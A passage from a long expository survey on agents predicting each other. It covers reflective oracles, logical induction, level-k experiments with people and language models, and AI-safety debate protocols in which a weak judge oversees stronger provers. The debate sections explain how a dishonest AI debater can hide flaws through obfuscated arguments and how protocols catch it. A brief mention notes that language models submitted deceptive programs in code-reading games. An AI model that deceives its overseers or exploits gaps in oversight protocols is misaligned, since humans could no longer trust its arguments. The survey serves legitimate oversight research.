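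He suggested that agents need experience of one another to coordinate, even if that experience is only imagined. FairBot can be understood this way, because one can work out what proof-based programs do through a series of imaginary rounds in which "provable" means "true in every round so far". In these rounds, FairBot plays the grim strategy from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But repeated games have many equilibria, some of them bad for everyone, and learning doesn't ensure that the players reach a good one.

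A reader replied that no player can be best in every game, because the best strategy depends on which equilibrium the others aim for. Demski agreed, but his complaint was broader. An agent acting alone can at least find the best choice given its uncertainty about its environment, but he saw no equally satisfying account of what to do when the environment contains other agents like itself.

### One oracle for every player

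Another approach is to make the players equal. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with two programs that play matching pennies, have unlimited time and know each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither finishes. Giving both a halting oracle doesn't help, because the oracle only answers questions about programs that have no oracle, and now both players have one.

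They define a different device, called a reflective oracle, which every player can use. A player asks it whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than a number *p*. M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes with probability *q*, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is below 0.5, M outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always say yes, which would make *q* equal 1. A *q* above 0.5 leads to a similar contradiction. But *q* = 0.5 is consistent, because M then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer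 at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle gives consistent answers about all such programs at once.

A player can ask the oracle which action has the higher expected payoff, given what the others do. When all players choose this way, they play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time. An avoider can ask the oracle the same question as the predictor, but this doesn't reveal the prediction, because the oracle randomizes separately each time.

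If only one player has the oracle, the players are unequal again. An opponent running an ordinary deterministic program outputs 1 with probability 0 or 1, so the oracle reveals its move, and the player with the oracle wins every round. Even when both players have the oracle, they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each holds the other's action fixed while comparing its own options. Two FairBots would cooperate.

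### Learning who the opponent is

Reflective oracles also helped with an older problem in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies and update them during a repeated game. Such players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability to what the others actually do, a condition they called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about it.

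Allowing every ordinary program as a possible strategy isn't enough. Suppose a player of matching pennies gives some probability to each program, and its own best reply is also an ordinary program with no randomness. Another program can then run that reply and beat it every round. But the player gave this opponent some probability too, so it should eventually learn to predict the opponent's moves and start winning, which contradicts its losing every round.

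*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with strategies that may consult a reflective oracle. This class includes all ordinary programs and the best replies to any reasonable beliefs about strategies in the class. A 2016 version of the work concentrated on games whose rules the players don't know and, according to the 2025 paper, didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

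When players know the rules of a repeated game, their behavior approaches a Nash equilibrium up to any small error. Players who don't know the rules also approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a possible environment at random, according to how likely it seems, acts as well as possible in it for a while, and then picks again. A player doesn't need to know in advance whether its opponent is a simple automaton or an elaborate learner, because its beliefs cover both.

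The strategies are also limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that get closer and closer to the right answer. The program can't calculate how close it has come, so a player never knows when to stop. Two real players would have to stop at some point, and if one stopped much earlier than the other, they would no longer be using the same oracle.

### Trusting one's own later decisions

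A logical inductor can trust its own later beliefs in a way that a proof-based reasoner cannot. Roughly, if it learned today that it would later give a statement a probability above 95%, it would give that statement a probability of about 95% or more today. If today is day *n*, the later day can be as distant as day 2^*n*, when the inductor will have done far more computation.

This trust has to allow for exceptions, which a soundness principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" does not. One exception is the statement "I will later give this statement a probability below 50%". If the inductor learned that its later probability would be 50% or higher, it should conclude that the statement is false, however much it trusts itself. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state the result with a blurred threshold, so that probabilities very close to the threshold count only partly.

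Demski and colleagues looked for a corresponding result about decisions. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to change what that self will do, even when it can. They study two versions of updateless decision theory, both of which use the agent's original beliefs. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, and UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately.

For UDT 1.1, the result requires only a fairness assumption: payoffs depend on what the agent does, not on whether it modified itself to do it. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it. But UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so the agent has no later decisions to trust.

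An agent using UDT 1.0 can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press will be red with probability above 2/3, red seems better each time, so it may press red twice and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good. This assumption makes self-modification pointless, but it comes close to assuming that the agent already trusts itself.

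Their main theorem has the agent reason about its later choice without knowing what it will be. Suppose a robot can rewire itself now so that it will later take action *x*:

1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as only pretending to, if it will take *x* later anyway. This is a finer version of the fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later one.
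3. The robot expects at least as much from leaving the later choice open, provided that the choice will be the one in the best combination.
4. It is certain that this choice will also look best when considered on its own.
5. It is certain that its later self will choose whatever looks best on its own. It therefore has nothing to gain from the rewiring.

Lines 3, 4 and 5 are assumptions about the robot's expectations. The theorem also assumes that each modification changes the response to only one observation and can't force further modifications.

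Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument because no line requires the robot to prove that its later conclusions are true. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic reasoning. But they assume much of the trust instead of deriving it. They compare line 3 to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present the theorems as sketches and hope to replace some of the assumptions with a version of logical induction.

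The robot's later self also decides using the same original beliefs and the same rule, so the theorem doesn't cover a successor that reasons better. Demski and colleagues say they hope to apply their work to people's trust in AI systems, but they prove nothing about it.

### Judging a stronger reasoner

Logical induction covers one case of a weaker reasoner judging a stronger one. Suppose a powerful program answers a long series of yes-or-no questions, each of which some slow calculation could settle. The inductor can't run the program or the calculations in time, but it can quickly write down the statement "the program's answer to question *n* is correct". If the program is always right, every such statement is provable, so the inductor's probability for the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 100%. If the program is right 90% of the time and its errors follow no pattern that an efficient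 trader could use, the probability approaches 90%.

The inductor can then learn from answers it couldn't have found itself. Suppose it gives the program a 1% chance of being wrong about a question, and thinks the program is equally likely to say yes or no. If the program says yes, the chance that the answer is wrong is at most 1% divided by 50%, or 2%. The inductor doesn't need to prove that the program's reasoning is sound, and the program may use stronger axioms and more computation than the inductor does.

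The questions must have answers that the inductor's own axioms can eventually confirm, and the inductor's trust depends only on the program's record. If the program answers a billion questions correctly and then gives only wrong answers, the inductor will eventually distrust it, but there is no limit on how many wrong answers it may believe first. If the program gives only one wrong answer, the inductor may well believe it.

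## 1995–2026: how people and language models predict weaker and stronger opponents

A logical inductor needs a long record before it can judge another reasoner. People often have to predict strangers without such a record, and since the 1990s economists have used short laboratory games to study how they do it. Players vary in how many steps of each other's thinking they work through, which is a matter of computation, and in how many steps they expect the others to take. Their axioms make no difference in these games.

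### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the best-known of these games, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who thinks the others will pick at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who thinks everyone else will pick 33 picks 22, and repeating this reasoning gives 15 and then 10. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0.

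Level-*k* reasoning describes players by how far they follow this sequence. A level-0 player picks 50 or a random number. A level-*k* player picks the best reply to level-(*k* − 1) players, which is 50 × (2/3)^*k* if we ignore the small effect of the player's own number on the average.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had groups of 15 to 18 people play for a prize of about $13. Among the 67 players in the two-thirds version, the average first choice was about 37 and nobody picked 0. Almost half picked numbers close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth went further. When Nagel changed the fraction to one half, choices clustered around 25 and 12.5 instead, so many players seemed to be working down from 50.

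One can also reach 0 by starting from 100. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so nobody should pick more than 67. If nobody does, nobody should pick more than 44, and so on down to 0. Game theorists often present the solution this way, but Nagel found that this reasoning didn't fit most players' choices.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after each one. The choices fell from round to round, but the players kept reasoning to the same depth from a lower starting point. When Nagel measured the steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice was about two steps down in every round.

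### Why the deepest reasoner can lose

The average pick in Nagel's first round was about 37, so the target was about 24.5. A player who picked 22 missed it by 2.5, and one who picked 33 missed it by 8.5. Someone who had worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have missed it by 24.5, more than someone who picked 48, because reasoning that far helps only if the other players do it too.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) describes players who take different numbers of steps of reasoning. Players who take no steps choose at random. Every other player believes that everyone else takes fewer steps than they do, but knows the relative proportions of players at each lower step. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ, so a fraction *e*^(−τ)τ^*k*/*k*! of players take *k* steps.

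If τ is 1.5, about 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. A two-step player assumes nobody else takes two or more steps, so she believes 40% of the others choose at random and 60% pick 33. Their average would be 40, so she picks 27. A three-step player picks 24, and the choices level off at around 22 as the number of steps increases. In the simpler model, a level-10 player expects everyone else to be at level 9 and picks a number below 1.

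Camerer and colleagues' median estimate of τ across 24 data sets from the guessing game was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 also fit the results of nearly 100 other games.

With two players, neither has to predict the other. The target is a third of the sum, which is always closer to the lower number, so picking 0 can't lose. The cognitive hierarchy model implies that everyone who takes at least one step of reasoning will pick 0. Camerer and colleagues found more zeros with two players than with three, but far fewer than the model predicts. Some people evidently miss the best choice even when it doesn't depend on what they believe about their opponent.

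### Students against graduates and computers

Both models assume that players think they reason further than everyone else, so neither describes a player who knows that the opponent is stronger. Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, created this situation by telling undergraduates who their opponents were. Each undergraduate played the two-thirds game in a group of eight for $10. The opponents included graduate students in economics, who were trained in such games and had played one another a few days earlier, and computers, which the undergraduates were told picked numbers at random.

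| Seven opponents | Students | Average choice | Median choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 33 |
| Graduate students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 |

The students picked lower numbers against the graduates, and 10% of them played the equilibrium or very close to it, which nobody did against fellow undergraduates. In the game against computers, the best choice is about 32 however far ahead a player can think, so the results show how many students could take even one step of reasoning. Only 49% picked a number between 30 and 37.

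Another 54 students each gave eight answers, for groups that ranged from seven computers to seven graduates. About 43% lowered their number as graduates replaced computers, from an average of 34 to 16. About 44% gave answers that went up and down without any pattern and averaged around 45. The overall average therefore combines two kinds of player, those who adapt to the opponent and those who don't seem to reason about the opponent at all.

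Agranov and colleagues suggest that a student can predict graduates who reason further than she does just by assuming they are one level above her. A level-2 student would normally pick 22. She expects graduates to reply to 22 with about 15, so she picks about 10. The extra step takes only a little more of the reasoning she already does. The students who adapted behaved as if they expected the graduates to pick about 15 on average.

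A player's number, low or high, is therefore weak evidence of her ability, since it may reflect what she believes about the others. For example, a strong reasoner will pick a high number if she thinks her opponents are weak.

### Raising the stakes

Alaoui and Penta theorize in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014) that people think another step ahead when the incentives seem to justify the effort. In their theory, people use fewer steps than they are capable of against a weaker opponent and as many as they can against a stronger one.

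They tested this on 120 students in Barcelona with a two-player game. Each player names a whole number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player whose number is exactly one below the opponent's receives 20 more, and players who name the same number each receive 10 more. Someone who ignores the opponent names 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best reply to itself.

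Half the students learned whether their opponent studied mathematics and sciences or humanities. The other half took a test with logic puzzles and learned whether their opponent had scored high or low. In some games, a student played against the number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing a fellow member. These games tested whether students consider what their opponent believes. The table gives the average choices, combining the science students and high scorers as "stronger" and the others as "weaker". These labels reflect the students' likely beliefs, not measured skill in the game.

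| Opponent | Stronger group, bonus of 20 | Stronger group, bonus of 80 | Weaker group, bonus of 20 | Weaker group, bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the player's own group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| From the other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| From the other group, playing within it | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

A bonus of 80 tokens instead of 20 led both groups to name lower numbers, as the theory predicts. With the smaller bonus, the stronger group named higher numbers against weaker opponents. The difference between the top and bottom rows is clear, but the differences between neighboring rows are too small to be certain. This pattern disappeared with the larger bonus. Alaoui and Penta suggest that, with enough money at stake, the stronger students expected the weaker ones to reason roughly as well as they did.

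The weaker group didn't adjust to its opponents, and it named lower numbers than the stronger group throughout. Lower numbers didn't earn more, so this doesn't show that the weaker group reasoned better. The most profitable choice was 17 or 18, depending on the treatment, and the equilibrium choice of 11 earned the least in nearly all treatments.

### When thinking further pays

In *Cognitive ability, character skills, and learning to play equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2015) gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 60-question test of abstract reasoning. The students then played a guessing game in groups of three, with ten rounds so they could learn from experience. In each round, the player whose guess was closest to 70% of the group's average guess won $6. Everyone knew whether each group member had scored in the top or bottom half on the test.

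In the first round, the two halves chose almost the same numbers, averaging 42.9 and 43.6, but their choices diverged with practice. In mixed groups, students from the top half earned $3.56 more over the ten rounds than students from the bottom half, although their average choices were nearly the same. In the last two rounds, all three players picked 0 in 29% of cases in groups drawn entirely from the top half, and in 13% of cases in groups drawn entirely from the bottom half.

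Gill and Prowse estimated the students' levels by counting steps from the previous round's average. Top-half students averaged 1.97 steps when both opponents were also from the top half, and 1.76 in mixed groups. Bottom-half students averaged 1.63 among themselves and 1.52 in mixed groups, a difference that could easily be chance. So only the stronger reasoners clearly adjusted to their opponents' strength.

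Reasoning further also increased earnings, unlike in Nagel's first round. In simulations based on the estimates, a bottom-half student in a mixed group would have earned about $14 over the last nine rounds at level 1 and $24 at level 4. Reasoning too far is less risky in a group of three than in a large group, because a player who picks a low number also pulls the target down. If the others pick 20 and 14, picking 10 makes the target 10.3 and wins. Picking 5 lowers the target to 9.1 and still wins, but picking 0 lowers it only to 7.9, and the player who picked 14 wins. Reasoning too far can therefore still reduce earnings, and in groups made up entirely of bottom-half students, level 4 earned slightly less than level 3.

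Results from other experiments conflict on who adapts to stronger opponents. Agranov and colleagues describe one from 2011 in which players faced the best or worst scorer on a quiz about strategic thinking. Some players adjusted their choices, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted which ones would.

Results with expert players have been even less stable. In the centipede game, two players take turns deciding whether to end the game or pass, and a player who reasons backward from the last turn ends it immediately. According to Gill and Prowse, a 2009 study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that 69% of chess players at international competitions ended the game on the first turn, including every grandmaster. In a close replication by Levitt, List and Sadoff two years later, only 4% did, and none of them were grandmasters. Grandmasters can reason backward, so the results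 probably differ because the players expected different things of each other.

### Do language models predict themselves better than others can?

Anyone with a copy of a language model can predict its behavior by running it. A harder test is whether the model can predict what it would do without doing it, and whether another model can predict this equally well. If the model predicts itself better than the other model does, it may have information about itself that an outside predictor lacks.

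In 2024, Binder and colleagues gave a model extra training in predicting its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained other models to predict the same answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first model predicted those answers better than the other models did. Binder and colleagues concluded that it had privileged access to its own workings.

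A later study disputed this, finding that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that being the same model adds nothing beyond that similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a position in between, accepting that models are better at modeling themselves because they can use the concepts they have learned, but arguing that the results don't show that models are aware of how they process information. For predicting a model in practice, the finding about similarity matters most. It resembles Rapoport's argument that two players who are alike can expect each other to decide alike, and it suggests that a predictor's similarity to the agent may matter in addition to the predictor's strength.

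*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests models for introspection without extra training. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. For two words w₁ and w₂ after a text C, the researchers calculated log P(w₁|C) − log P(w₂|C), which shows which word the model rates as more probable and by how much. They also asked the model which word was the better continuation. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match other models' probabilities.

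All good models favor the right word in ordinary text, so their answers match one another's probabilities even without self-knowledge. The researchers therefore also used texts on which models can differ more. In their experiment on judgments of grammar, they found no clear evidence of introspection.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests whether a model's description of itself predicts how often it will behave in a certain way in other situations. It compares these descriptions with forecasts based on other models' behavior. This is a demanding comparison, because a model that describes itself as cautious tells us little if most models are cautious. Across twelve models from six laboratories and nine public benchmarks, the study concluded that self-descriptions were generic, and it found no trend toward better self-description in more capable models. Anthropic, however, had reported that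 models' ability to detect their own internal activity grows with capability. Both results can be true, since noticing an internal state is different from forecasting behavior in a new setting.

One test in *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has a model use little computation to predict how it would answer with more. The model sees an ethical dilemma and, without reasoning step by step, gives the probability that it would take each of two actions. In another prompt, it predicts the probabilities it would give after reasoning at length. The researchers can compare both responses with the model's answer after it has reasoned. If the prediction only repeats the quick answer, the model hasn't foreseen what the extra reasoning would change.

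### Language models in guessing games

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played the two-thirds game in groups of three with ChatGPT and Claude. They knew who their opponents were but not what numbers the models had chosen. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, the versions used, both picked 50, the level-0 choice. Overestimating the models did not hurt the human players, because when two players pick 50, the third wins with any lower number. Even 0 wins, since the third player's choice pulls the target down. These models are several generations old, so their choices are weak evidence about how current ones would play.

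A model may also recognize the game. Textbooks and papers have discussed Nagel's experiment for three decades, so a model can repeat the standard analysis without reasoning about its opponents. Some prompts in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include the game's name, "p-Beauty Contest". One of them also guides the model's reasoning with a question about how the other players will adjust to the last target. A good score on such a prompt could come from recall, the hints or real prediction.

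*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) gives language models a game that an earlier experiment gave to 132 students and 130 professionals who knew game theory. Each model plays 25 separate rounds, and the game's description is disguised so that the model is less likely to recall it. In a further experiment, the prompt tells the model how much expertise to use. This tests whether a model can imitate a weaker or stronger player, not whether it can predict one. The game also has only two players, so the lower number always wins and the opponent's skill doesn't matter. A closer counterpart to the experiment with graduates and computers would use a larger group, leave the model's own role unchanged and vary only the description of its opponents.

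*BehaviorBench* (2026) has models play against records of real people's choices in the two-thirds game. A model that picks 0 because it has memorized the equilibrium will usually lose to people who play as Nagel's subjects did in the first round. This makes the test better than a game between models, which might all pick 0 for the same reason. But memorization can still help, because published papers also report typical human choices.

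### Models that read each other's programs

Games with visible code give a model more information about its opponent than a description does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had leading language models submit programs that played on their behalf, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code. They also tested whether the models could predict and classify such programs' strategies. The models played repeated games in pairs, during which their programs adapted, and also played in evolutionary settings that compared how well different strategies survived.

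Some of the programs cooperated, some maximized their own payoff and some were deceptive. A program can deceive an opponent that reads its code, because the opponent still has to work out what the code will do. A language model that judges a program by reading it lacks the protection that FairBot gets from demanding a proof.

Weak axioms are enough to predict programs that halt, so these games don't compare models by the strength of their axioms. A model that predicts such a program wrongly has made a mistake or done too little computation.

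Language models can also write proofs about programs that read each other's code. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable models wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues over about two months. Because the researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements and Lean checked every proof, they didn't have to predict what the agents would write or trust the agents' reasoning.

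## 2018–2026: debate and proof checking by a weaker judge

Duclaux and colleagues could rely on Lean because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Solving a Sudoku puzzle, for example, can take an hour of trial and error, but anyone can check a finished grid by confirming that it keeps the printed clues and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9. A 100 × 100 grid has 300 rows, columns and boxes to check, while every known method of solving large grids takes time that grows exponentially with the grid's size in the worst case.

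A weak judge can therefore settle any question whose answer is short and easy to check, however much computation went into finding it. But many claims can't be checked this way. If someone says that a puzzle has exactly 3,000 solutions, listing them doesn't show that there are no others. In the 1980s, computer scientists began to study how a judge could check claims by asking questions, and since 2018 researchers have tried to use this idea to oversee AI systems.

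### Questioning a prover

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe an interactive proof as an exchange between a powerful prover and a weak verifier who doesn't trust the prover. The verifier accepts the claim if it is true and, whatever the prover does, rejects it with high probability if it is false.

The sum-check protocol does this for claims about counting. Take the formula "*x* or *y*", where 1 means true and 0 means false. The polynomial *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up its values for the four possible assignments therefore counts the assignments that make the formula true, and there are three. Both parties use only the remainders left after division by the prime 101:

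1. The prover claims that the sum is 3. It adds up *g* over both values of *y* and sends the result, *p*(*x*) = *x* + 1.
2. The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 20, and asks the prover to justify *p*(20) = 21.
3. The prover puts 20 in place of *x* and sends *q*(*y*) = 20 − 19*y*.
4. The verifier checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 20 + 1 = 21. It picks another random number, say 7, and calculates *q*(7) = −113, which leaves the remainder 89.
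5. The verifier calculates *g*(20, 7) for itself. This is also −113, so it accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send *x* + 1, because the check in step 2 would fail, so it has to send a different line, such as 2*x* + 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so the chance that the verifier's random number falls on that point and the lie goes undetected is at most 1/101. Otherwise the prover has to justify another false value, 41 instead of 21, and again has at most a 1/101 chance of succeeding in the second round. Its total chance of success is at most 2/101, or just under 2%.

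For a polynomial in *n* variables, with degree at most *d* in each, and a prime *P*, a false claim survives with probability at most *nd*/*P*. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds. If the degree is at most 10 and the prime is just above 2^100, that probability is below 10^(−27). More computation doesn't help the prover, because it must send each polynomial before it learns the next random number.

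Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a polynomial-time verifier can use interactive proofs to check the answer to any problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. But the verifier has to put numbers such as 20 and 7 into a formula whose inputs are normally true or false, and it can't do this with a question such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgment as a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. They note that Shamir's theorem fails for calculations that consult a black box. Adding a second prover who argues against the first can get around this.

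### Two debaters and one judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and each system tries to win. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

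To find out what debate could achieve at best, they replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program and give the debaters unlimited computation. Consider this formula:

> There is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* for which "*x* or *y*" is true and *y* differs from *z*.

Alice says that the formula is true, so she picks *x* and *z*, and Bob picks *y*. Alice makes *x* true, waits for Bob to pick *y*, and gives *z* the opposite value. The judge only has to plug in the three values. If Alice had made *x* false, Bob would have made *y* false and won. If the formula had required her to pick *z* before Bob picked *y*, it would have been false, and Bob could have won by giving *y* the same value as *z*. When both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible games, but the judge sees only one, which is 100 moves long.

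Irving and colleagues use this to show that a polynomial-time judge with two perfect debaters can decide any problem that a program can solve with polynomial memory. Such a program may run for 2^100 steps, far too many for the judge to repeat, so Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the run. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and Alice states the contents halfway through that half. Each exchange has the form "there is a midpoint such that, for both halves, …", so the whole debate is a formula like the one above. After 100 exchanges, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

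Debate can also settle counts. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six:

| Range | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Her counts have to add up at every stage, so if a total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob can dispute it.

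The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a judge must read to decide correctly. Proving that some polynomial-time problem with an *n*-bit input requires more than about log *n* + 6 bits (26 when *n* is a million) would break a long-standing record in circuit complexity.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

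In the debate about primes, Bob had to know which half was wrong. Debaters with unlimited computation always know this, but real ones may not. Suppose a number *N* is the product of two secret primes of 1,000 digits each. Quick tests show that *N* isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them. Alice claims *N* is prime because no number from 2 to √*N* divides it. She splits this range in half and says neither half contains a divisor.

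Bob knows that one of these statements is false, but not which one. He has to guess, and a wrong guess sends the debate into a range where Alice is right. It takes more than 3,300 halvings to reach a single number, so Bob almost certainly loses, even though Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either. This difficulty is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had come up in experiments.

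The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid the problem by requiring the whole argument in writing. Alice writes out every step of a calculation that a person could have checked, given enough time. Bob repeats the calculation and points to the first step that differs, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation takes *T* steps, the debaters need time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, but the number of human judgments does not depend on *T*. An honest debater can win with this amount of computation even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation.

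People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she estimates a 3/4 probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who find such a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

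The protocol needs a number of judgments proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the final answer can shift when the probabilities of individual judgments shift slightly. It therefore saves work only if *K* is much smaller than √*T*, which means well below 1,000 for a calculation of a million steps. The constants are also large. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires millions of judgments on the disputed step. The theorem shows how the number of judgments grows but doesn't establish that the procedure is practical.

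*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that writing out the whole argument may also be impossible, because the version a person could check can be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. If the length is cubed, for example, 10,000 steps of reasoning become a trillion steps for the judge. Debaters would then have to split the argument into parts again, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

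### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debate so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bb gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

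Suppose Alice divides the possible divisors of *N* into a million ranges and says that none of them contains a divisor. Bob knows that a divisor exists but not where it is, so he gives each range a 99.9999% probability of being empty. Alice has no better information, so she can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. They are also consistent with a divisor existing, so her argument fails.

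The guarantee for Bob holds on average over many questions, and he needs computation comparable to Alice's. Alice can be sure of winning with an honest argument only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on the conclusion. If *N* were prime, the argument from a million ranges would be correct, but Bob could reject it in the same way. Alice would have to find a stable argument for the same conclusion, which she may not be able to do efficiently.

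An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error, and the revised version is dated July 2026.

### Random checks of sensitive arguments

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then proved a stronger result in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Their protocol covers the same class of problems but works on each individual question instead of on average. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice names 66 that she says do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice had named only 50 papers, one mistake would be enough to overturn the claim,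 and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 2%.

The general protocol works as follows:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers have to imply the claim.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the claim must have a total weight of at least 1. Bob keeps the sum of all the weights, ρ, as small as possible.
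3. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the argument is too sensitive to mistakes and Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, and Alice defends her answer to it in the same way.
5. After *d* rounds, the judge decides the remaining question directly.

If the claim is false, correcting all of Alice's wrong answers would overturn it. Her wrong answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over *d* rounds, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is about 3.9. In the argument about *N*, a divisor in any one of the million ranges would overturn the claim, so ρ is a million.

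With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim in each debate, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch it with 99% probability. Each debate uses one human judgment. Checking every subclaim, with 99 at each level, would take about 9.5 billion judgments.

Bob can follow this method without knowing Alice's strategy, whereas in the 2025 protocol his winning strategy may depend on hers. Li and colleagues think this difference will make the new protocol easier to use in training. But Alice must still be able to solve the subclaims herself. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for it. In the example with ρ = 4 and five rounds, any such protocol needs at least 819 judgments to reach the right answer at least 90% of the time, assuming that all the final questions are different.

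Chen and colleagues try to do without the second debater, because debate assumes that the two systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the result of a calculation stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgments change. The verifier can then check a sample of the judgments, and the sample size grows roughly as 1/ε. Their method, like that of Li and colleagues, cannot check arguments that depend on every judgment being right.

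### Seventeen million lines of Lean

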